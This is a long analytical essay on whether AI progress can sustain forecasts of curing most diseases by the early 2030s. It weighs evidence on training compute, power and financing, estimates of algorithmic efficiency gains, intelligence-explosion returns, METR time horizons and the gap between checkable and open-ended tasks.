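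The report forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will need about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power plants can generate. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts and think the US power supply will probably grow enough to support runs of around 10 gigawatts.

Construction in 2026 supports this. Data centers are usually compared by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match their computing power. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, an 8.6-month run would need about 11 million H100s to reach 10²⁹ FLOP. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The record would then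 have to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to reach 11 million by January 2030, and companies can also link several sites. But if runs really have settled at two months, reaching 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 48 million H100s, more than twice all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

Data center plans also change. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would take the equivalent of four to five million H100s. By June 2026, Epoch's list of future record holders for late 2027 contained other sites, the largest with the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a company that wants one ready for a training run in early 2030 has to start building by about the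 end of 2027.

*AI in 2030* expected the installed computing power of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, and sales since then are consistent with that rate or a slightly higher one. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that chip production could support training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, ten times more than current growth requires. But a new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so output in 2030 depends mostly on factories that companies have already started or will start soon.

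The more immediate difficulty is competition for existing chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting one had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the units in which AI companies bill their customers, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. *AI in 2030* argued that serving customers would not hold back training, because better models are also cheaper to use for a given quality of answer. OpenAI's use of its compute is slight evidence against this. The share for research and training fell from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025. But total compute grew fourfold, so research still had far more than the year before.

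Developers increased the amount of text they train models on 2.7-fold a year. If that trend continues, they could use up all public human-written text before 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. They can also train on images and video, or have models generate training material. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and had the model generate trillions of tokens of attempted solutions.

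This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues warn that where checking is difficult, as in generating scientific hypotheses, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. This is a more serious problem for medicine than a shortage of text, because a hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease may take years of experiments to test, whereas a proof checker can check a million attempted proofs overnight. Developers could therefore build enough data centers to reach 10²⁹ FLOP on schedule and still have training material that improves a model's mathematics more than its biology.

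**Money.** *AI in 2030* treats investment as the largest uncertainty. A cluster that could handle the 2030 training run would cost more than $100 billion, which the report considers plausible if AI companies' revenue keeps growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in a single quarter in early 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. So far, customers and investors have supplied money faster than the forecast required.

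The companies that build most of the data centers are closer to their financial limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. Such financing can last for years if lenders expect large profits, but it can stop abruptly if they change their minds.

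The evidence from 2026 suggests that a training run of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP is achievable around 2030, and that a lack of money is the most likely obstacle. Sustaining that growth afterward looks much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. At the end of 2025, they had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

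After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. To keep up fourfold growth, total spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year. If spending is perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy dramatically. If spending levels off, companies will still add better chips every year, but training compute will grow much more slowly through the first half of the 2030s, when most diseases are predicted to be cured.

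## Measuring progress in algorithms

Training compute will probably grow more slowly in the early 2030s, but AI could still improve quickly if developers learn to do more with each chip. Estimates of their past progress range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. Over five years, 3-fold annual progress compounds to a factor of 243, and 60-fold progress to almost 800 million.

### Treating better methods as extra compute

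Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic progress in one measure by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a starting date. The gain includes improvements from better training data. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the methods of 2024 would have needed nine times as much to produce an equally capable one, the model's effective compute is 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 terms.

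This definition compares a real model with a hypothetical one, since no developer in 2024 spent 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model. Researchers therefore have to infer the gain from existing models. Some track the least compute used to reach a given score, and others fit a statistical model to data on compute, time and capability.

### Following the least compute

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a test score and tracks the smallest training compute with which any model has reached it. This minimum falls as developers become more efficient, and its slope on a logarithmic scale gives the yearly rate. Scher (2025) did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* for models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. Scher fitted a separate line for each of a dozen scores, and the yearly reductions in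 compute ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. A weighted average of the slopes gave 57-fold, rounded to 60× in the title.

The extreme results come from drawing lines through very few points. Scher fits each line to between two and eight record-setting models, so one bad compute estimate can change the slope. These errors don't cancel out, because the method always picks the smallest compute, which makes a model with underestimated compute especially likely to set a record. Before Scher corrected a few such underestimates, the overall rate was around 200-fold.

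The slope is also distorted when the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with roughly a tenth of the compute, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another very large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

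### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to write down how capability depends on compute and methods, and then estimate the unknown numbers from data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability rises with compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, the researchers looked at families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods, so that only compute varied within a family. Once they had *k*, they could work out *b* for every other model. On average *k* was 0.168, and among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. An efficiency gain of *g* raises capability by *k* × ln(*g*), so a year's progress was worth

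*g* = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of algorithmic progress is very sensitive to *k*. If *k* is small, less of the observed improvement is attributed to compute and more to methods, and each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute. The researchers had only 12 models in three families from which to estimate *k*. The Llama 2 family implies 4-fold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20-fold, and the full range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

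Some statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, including the best-known estimate, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the gains from those methods get counted as gains from compute, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with little compute have better methods, the estimate is too high. In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Ho called this objection potentially devastating and accepted that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his paper estimated.

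*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates a separate effect for each major developer instead of assuming that their methods are equal. Its data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, so the assumption of equal methods was badly wrong. Progress shared by all developers came to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

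### Why the estimates disagree

Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their figure covers only pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers use feedback and exercises to make the model more useful. Since late 2024, developers have used post-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the estimate is a better guide to progress before then.

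Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also estimate that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year, but they measure the cost of running a trained model. The price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between 2024 and 2025, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models that anyone may download and run, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the computing. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices to isolate the contribution of algorithms.

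The match between the two figures is largely a coincidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes (2026) argues that running costs fall mainly through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model is nearly as good and much cheaper to run, but someone has to train the large one first. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train.

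Distillation also helps explain why Scher's figures are so high. They measure catch-up, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. A developer catching up knows the goal is achievable, may know how others achieved it, and can often train on the leader's output. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year. But it writes much longer answers, so it takes more computing to run than the older, larger model. Some of the computing has therefore only moved from training to use.

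In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year when all training compute is counted, including post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. His guess is a judgment that draws on the other estimates, and he jokes that it could change from day to day.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Pretraining compute, 2012 to 2023 |
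| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3× | Compute to run a model at a fixed score |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | Progress shared by all developers, 2023 to 2024 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1× to 50×) | Training compute of leading models |
| Scher | 16× (median) or 57× (average) | Catching up with an existing capability |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× (2× to 50×) | All training compute; a best guess |

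A forecast about curing diseases assumes abilities that no model has yet, so it depends on progress at the frontier. Catch-up rates are the wrong measure of that progress, but they suggest that once a model can do useful biology, many laboratories will soon have access to a cheap model that can do the same.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3-fold a year (2.83-fold before rounding) amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead tests the algorithms directly to find out which inventions produced that gain.

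They began with a small transformer and swapped its components one at a time for older versions, including the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the weights. Then they measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. A modern transformer with all the improvements was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after including published estimates for three inventions they hadn't tested, they could account for only about a 76-fold gain, leaving a 290-fold gap unexplained.

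They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. Each network's prediction error fell as compute rose, toward a floor set by the unpredictability of language itself. Above that floor, the error was proportional to

compute⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM and compute⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for the transformer

Because of this difference, the transformer's advantage grows with compute. To match an LSTM that uses compute *C*, a transformer needs compute proportional to *C* to the power 0.067/0.093, or *C*⁰·⁷². Its advantage is therefore proportional to *C*⁰·²⁸, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend implies a 352-fold advantage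 for even an early transformer.

The other large gain came from a change in how developers split their compute between a bigger network and more text. They had followed a 2020 rule, named after lead author Kaplan, that favored bigger networks. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wasted little compute in small models but more in large ones. At 2023 compute budgets, correcting it improved efficiency by a calculated 3.7-fold, assuming developers had actually followed the old rule.

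Together with a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. The total still falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. The gap might come from better data, the many small inventions the researchers did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

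The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. According to Ho, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers extended their trend by a factor of more than 100,000. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few people have studied how LSTMs behave at scale, and better tuning might have improved their results. Still, the two large changes account for most of the progress throughout that range. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that the paper understates how much depends on scale. The paper counts a constant 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, while other studies have found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that keep rising with compute.

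If efficiency gains grow with compute, they will slow when compute growth slows. With compute growing fivefold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 5⁰·²⁸, or 57% a year, even with no new inventions. If compute grew only 1.49-fold a year, as it would if spending on each run stayed flat, the advantage would grow 12% a year. Forethought, working from an earlier version of the paper with larger totals, calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew from 2017 to 2025. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, with most of that gain coming from the switch to transformers.

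Slower compute growth could also make new methods harder to find. A method that helps only in very large models may look useless in a small test, so a developer has to risk an expensive run to discover its value. The slowdown that seems likely in the early 2030s could therefore slow the growth of both parts of effective compute.

Mertens and colleagues' data on released models also suggest that compute matters most at the frontier. They estimate that compute explains 77% of the score of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the score of the best later one, GPT-4.5. Their estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two seems too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about eight times the public estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 used less, better methods explain more of its score. The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models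 were still new.

### How much comes from better data

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could have improved 10-fold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two designs don't look that different. He thinks much of the improvement comes from training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they select text carefully, pay experts to write more of it, and have models generate examples of the tasks they want a new model to do well.

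Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by choosing a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Switching from the oldest text to the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times the compute. Changing both was equivalent to a 1.57-fold increase in compute per year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is much less than the 44-fold increase that multiplying the separate gains would give (12 × 3.7 ≈ 44), so here too the gains overlapped.

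Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of what leading models use, so the balance may be different for those models. A small network can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to the recipe made larger training runs possible, a benefit their comparison doesn't measure. The comparison also leaves out post-training, the source of many recent gains.

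If data is the main source of progress, the rate of progress will vary by subject. Checkable training material is much easier to produce for mathematics than for biology, so a rate measured on general benchmarks may overstate progress in biology. The gains from filtering are also limited, because filtering only selects better pages from the same internet.

### The combined rate

Multiplying fivefold growth in compute by the yearly gain in efficiency gives the growth in effective compute:

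| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time | Growth over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× |
| 3× | 15× | 3.1 months | 760,000× |
| 10× | 50× | 2.1 months | 310 million× |
| 50× | 250× | 1.5 months | 980 billion× |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses growth of 10-fold a year and calls this conservative. Compute accounts for about 4-fold, which leaves only about 2.5-fold to come from algorithms. Over five years, the fastest growth in Ho's 80% range for efficiency alone would produce a gain almost ten million times as large as the slowest. Estimates of past growth in compute range from fourfold to sixfold a year, a difference of less than eightfold over the same period.

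The multiplication is valid only if the two factors don't count the same gain twice, and Byrnes thinks people often double-count. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed. The company buys more chips, the larger cluster runs at only 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. They may fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency. But an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips, assuming the usual 60%, has already counted that gain.

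In 2025, Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, but Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates this figure. Seven years at that rate would be a 16,000-fold gain, whereas Byrnes estimates that core algorithms have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes admits having no experience training language models, while Amodei has led such work for years and can see results that Anthropic doesn't publish. Amodei also gave 4-fold as the current rate and cited 1.68-fold for 2020, so compounding the 4-fold rate over seven years exaggerates his claim. A 4-fold rate is also well within Ho's range.

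Algorithmic gains that depend on scale also complicate forecasts. The 15-fold rate may describe the recent past well, but if compute growth falls to 2.5-fold, the combined rate would be less than 7.5-fold (2.5 times 3), because part of the threefold algorithmic gain came from the growth in compute.

### When AI does the research

AI might also speed up the search for better algorithms. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, each improvement would make those systems more numerous or more capable, so the next improvement would come sooner. Ho notes that people who expect such an "intelligence explosion" often expect it to eliminate most cancers or compress a century of technological progress into a decade, a forecast very close to Amodei's. An explosion driven by software would also avoid the limits on chips and money because it would use existing hardware.

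Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, the returns are *r*. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that the same improvements make models cheaper to run. Every doubling of efficiency then doubles the AI workforce. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. With twice the workforce, the time it takes changes by a factor of

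2^(1/*r*) / 2

At *r* = 1 this factor is 1, and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 2, the next three take about 4, 3 and 2 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If *r* is 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows as the feedback weakens.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that two kinds of return must both exceed 1. AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to learn to do more of them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli estimates the returns for new tasks at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, based on the growing length of tasks AI models can complete.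 The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

A value of 1.07 is barely above the threshold. By the formula above, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before. Tadepalli ran simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, and 49% produced an explosion. That share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The disagreement over the yearly rate of algorithmic progress is therefore the largest source of uncertainty about an explosion.

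Earlier estimates of the returns also fell on both sides of 1. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho writes that many of them were based on 3-fold progress a year, and that using his guess of 10-fold would make them several times higher. But they also attributed all of that progress to researchers. If much of it came from running a few old inventions at larger scale, researchers contributed less than assumed, and the returns to more effort are lower. Ho can't say which correction is larger.

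The main objection to an explosion is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them. Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones because, according to a GPT-4.5 developer, many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, so its 49% estimate probably overstates the chance of an explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

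AI researchers might get around this by choosing their experiments better or finding improvements that don't depend on scale. Patel and Han cite a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could improve training data by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Forethought's notes on scale add that today's much larger compute budgets may let researchers find inventions that nobody could have noticed before, in which case past returns are a poor guide to future ones, which could be higher or lower.

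Ho doubts there will be an explosion because he expects the shortage of compute to slow progress substantially, though he is sure that automated research would speed it up to some extent. He still sees a roughly 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a single year. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would take about seven years to grow that much.

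## From compute to capability

Developers have been increasing training compute fivefold a year and improving efficiency perhaps threefold, which together multiply effective compute by 15 each year. A forecast about medicine depends on what the resulting models can do, and their abilities may grow at a very different rate.

### What ten times the compute buys

Researchers call the relation between compute and performance a scaling law. In the small transformers that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested, the part of the prediction error that training can remove was proportional to compute⁻⁰·⁰⁹³. Ten times the compute multiplies that error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁹³, or 0.81, which is a reduction of 19%. Another tenfold increase removes 19% of what remains. To halve the error, a developer needs

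2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700

times the compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 1,700, for a total of about 3 million. At fivefold growth a year, each halving takes 4.6 years. Larger models may follow a different exponent, but in any scaling law of this form, each equal percentage improvement costs the same multiple of compute.

A small fall in a model's error rate can greatly increase the length of task it can finish. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right. If it fails at 1% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If it fails at 0.5%, it has the same chance of finishing a 138-step task. Task length in this simple calculation is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it grows exponentially if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year. The calculation ignores real models' ability to notice and repair their mistakes. In *What the hell happened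 with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin gives a similar explanation for why coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025, which is that the chance of a mistake at each step fell until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself.

### Two models on three scales

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. The advance between them looks larger on some measures than on others.

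| Measure | GPT-4o | o3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | roughly equal | roughly equal | almost none |
| Capability score | 127 | 149 | 22 points |
| Time horizon | 5 minutes | 119 minutes | about 24-fold |

The losses and capability scores come from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The time horizons come from *Time Horizon 1.1* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

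Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss helps forecast how strong a model will be at that point. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and successful attempts change its weights. Much of o3's advantage came from that stage, according to Lorica.

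The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks into one capability score. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between them. That score follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero when the benchmark is much too hard for the model, rises steeply when difficulty and capability are close, and levels off near 100% when the benchmark is much too easy. Models can therefore go from failing a benchmark to nearly solving it while their capability rises at the same rate as before.

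Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while time horizons have doubled every few months. These trends are compatible because the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, so it rises linearly when the horizon grows exponentially. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, each doubling corresponds to 14 × 3.6/12 = 4.2 points on the index. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points and 4.6 doublings apart, which gives a similar 4.8 points per doubling.

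Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI ability is growing exponentially, because no scale of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but there is no reason to think that the step from 127 to 128 on an index of AI ability is as large as the step from 148 to 149. By this argument, we can say that o3 is better than GPT-4o but not that it is 24 times as good. The objection applies less to time horizons, since an hour of work is a real unit, though a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful.

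A change in slope is more informative than the shape of a curve, but the measures also differ on when progress sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Epoch AI also finds that non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024, less than half the rate at the frontier.

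The decline in pretraining loss sped up much later. Using losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the logarithmic measure fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The general indices show no such break in 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the acceleration is better evidence about programming than about biology.

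### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, then runs the AI model on each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

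chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of 10 hours and, as an illustration, *b* = 0.86. It succeeds at 80% of 2-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks. A user who needs 80% reliability would call this a 2-hour model.

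A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about 10 hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model succeeds at about half of such tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

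METR's estimates of the doubling time have shortened since 2025:

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | latest update | 3.6 months | 10× |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest figure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. An increase from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so the new rate is plausible even without a curve fit.

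The table does not show a steady acceleration. The estimates cover different periods, and METR changed the tasks between them. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days that year, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress has clearly sped up since the early years, but a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR had reported for models since 2024.

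The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was so wide because the tests contained too few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November update were meant to address this problem. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% was plausible.

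In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task is half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. The rate would change only if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR's best professionals had done the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

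The same reasoning applies to another of METR's caveats, that the people it hires are new to the code they work on. Wiblin thinks someone who knows the code well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. Dividing every horizon by ten would set the curve back 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current rate.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Nearly all these measurements come from tasks that can be scored automatically. These tasks are also the easiest to train on, because a developer can run the model's code and reinforce whatever the model did in the attempts that worked.

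Mathematics provides the best evidence that this kind of training can lead to original work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a full year. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just searching for counterexamples.

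*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published in 2025, listed proving a substantive new theorem without help as a task on which larger models had not yet improved much. Within about a year, AI was doing it regularly. Open-ended biology could change as abruptly, so AI's weak performance there today is only modest evidence of how it will perform in 2030.

But mathematical ideas can also be checked faster than biological ones. If one idea in 100 is right, a model with a proof checker can try 1,000 overnight and keep the ten or so that pass. A laboratory that takes six months to test each idea, and can test five at once, needs ten years to test 100. The laboratory benefits from AI only to the extent that the AI's *first* suggestions are good, which takes judgment about problems that nobody can check quickly.

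METR has begun to test judgment directly, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar".

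AI models appear to do much worse on AI companies' internal work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models handle tasks that come up inside the company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons based on Epoch's index. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80% reliability is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

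Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% reliability, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. Employees may also give models tasks that are impossible as stated, an objection Naam considers. Even if the gap were a fifth as large, a model with a horizon of many hours on METR's tests could be trusted with less than an hour of ordinary research work.

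How much this gap matters for a ten-year forecast depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings. If horizons on messy work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would stay just over two years behind the published curve, but if they doubled every seven months, the lag would grow each year. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, but four months is a short period. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to transform society but think the speed will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability, which they say predictions of a compressed century neglect.

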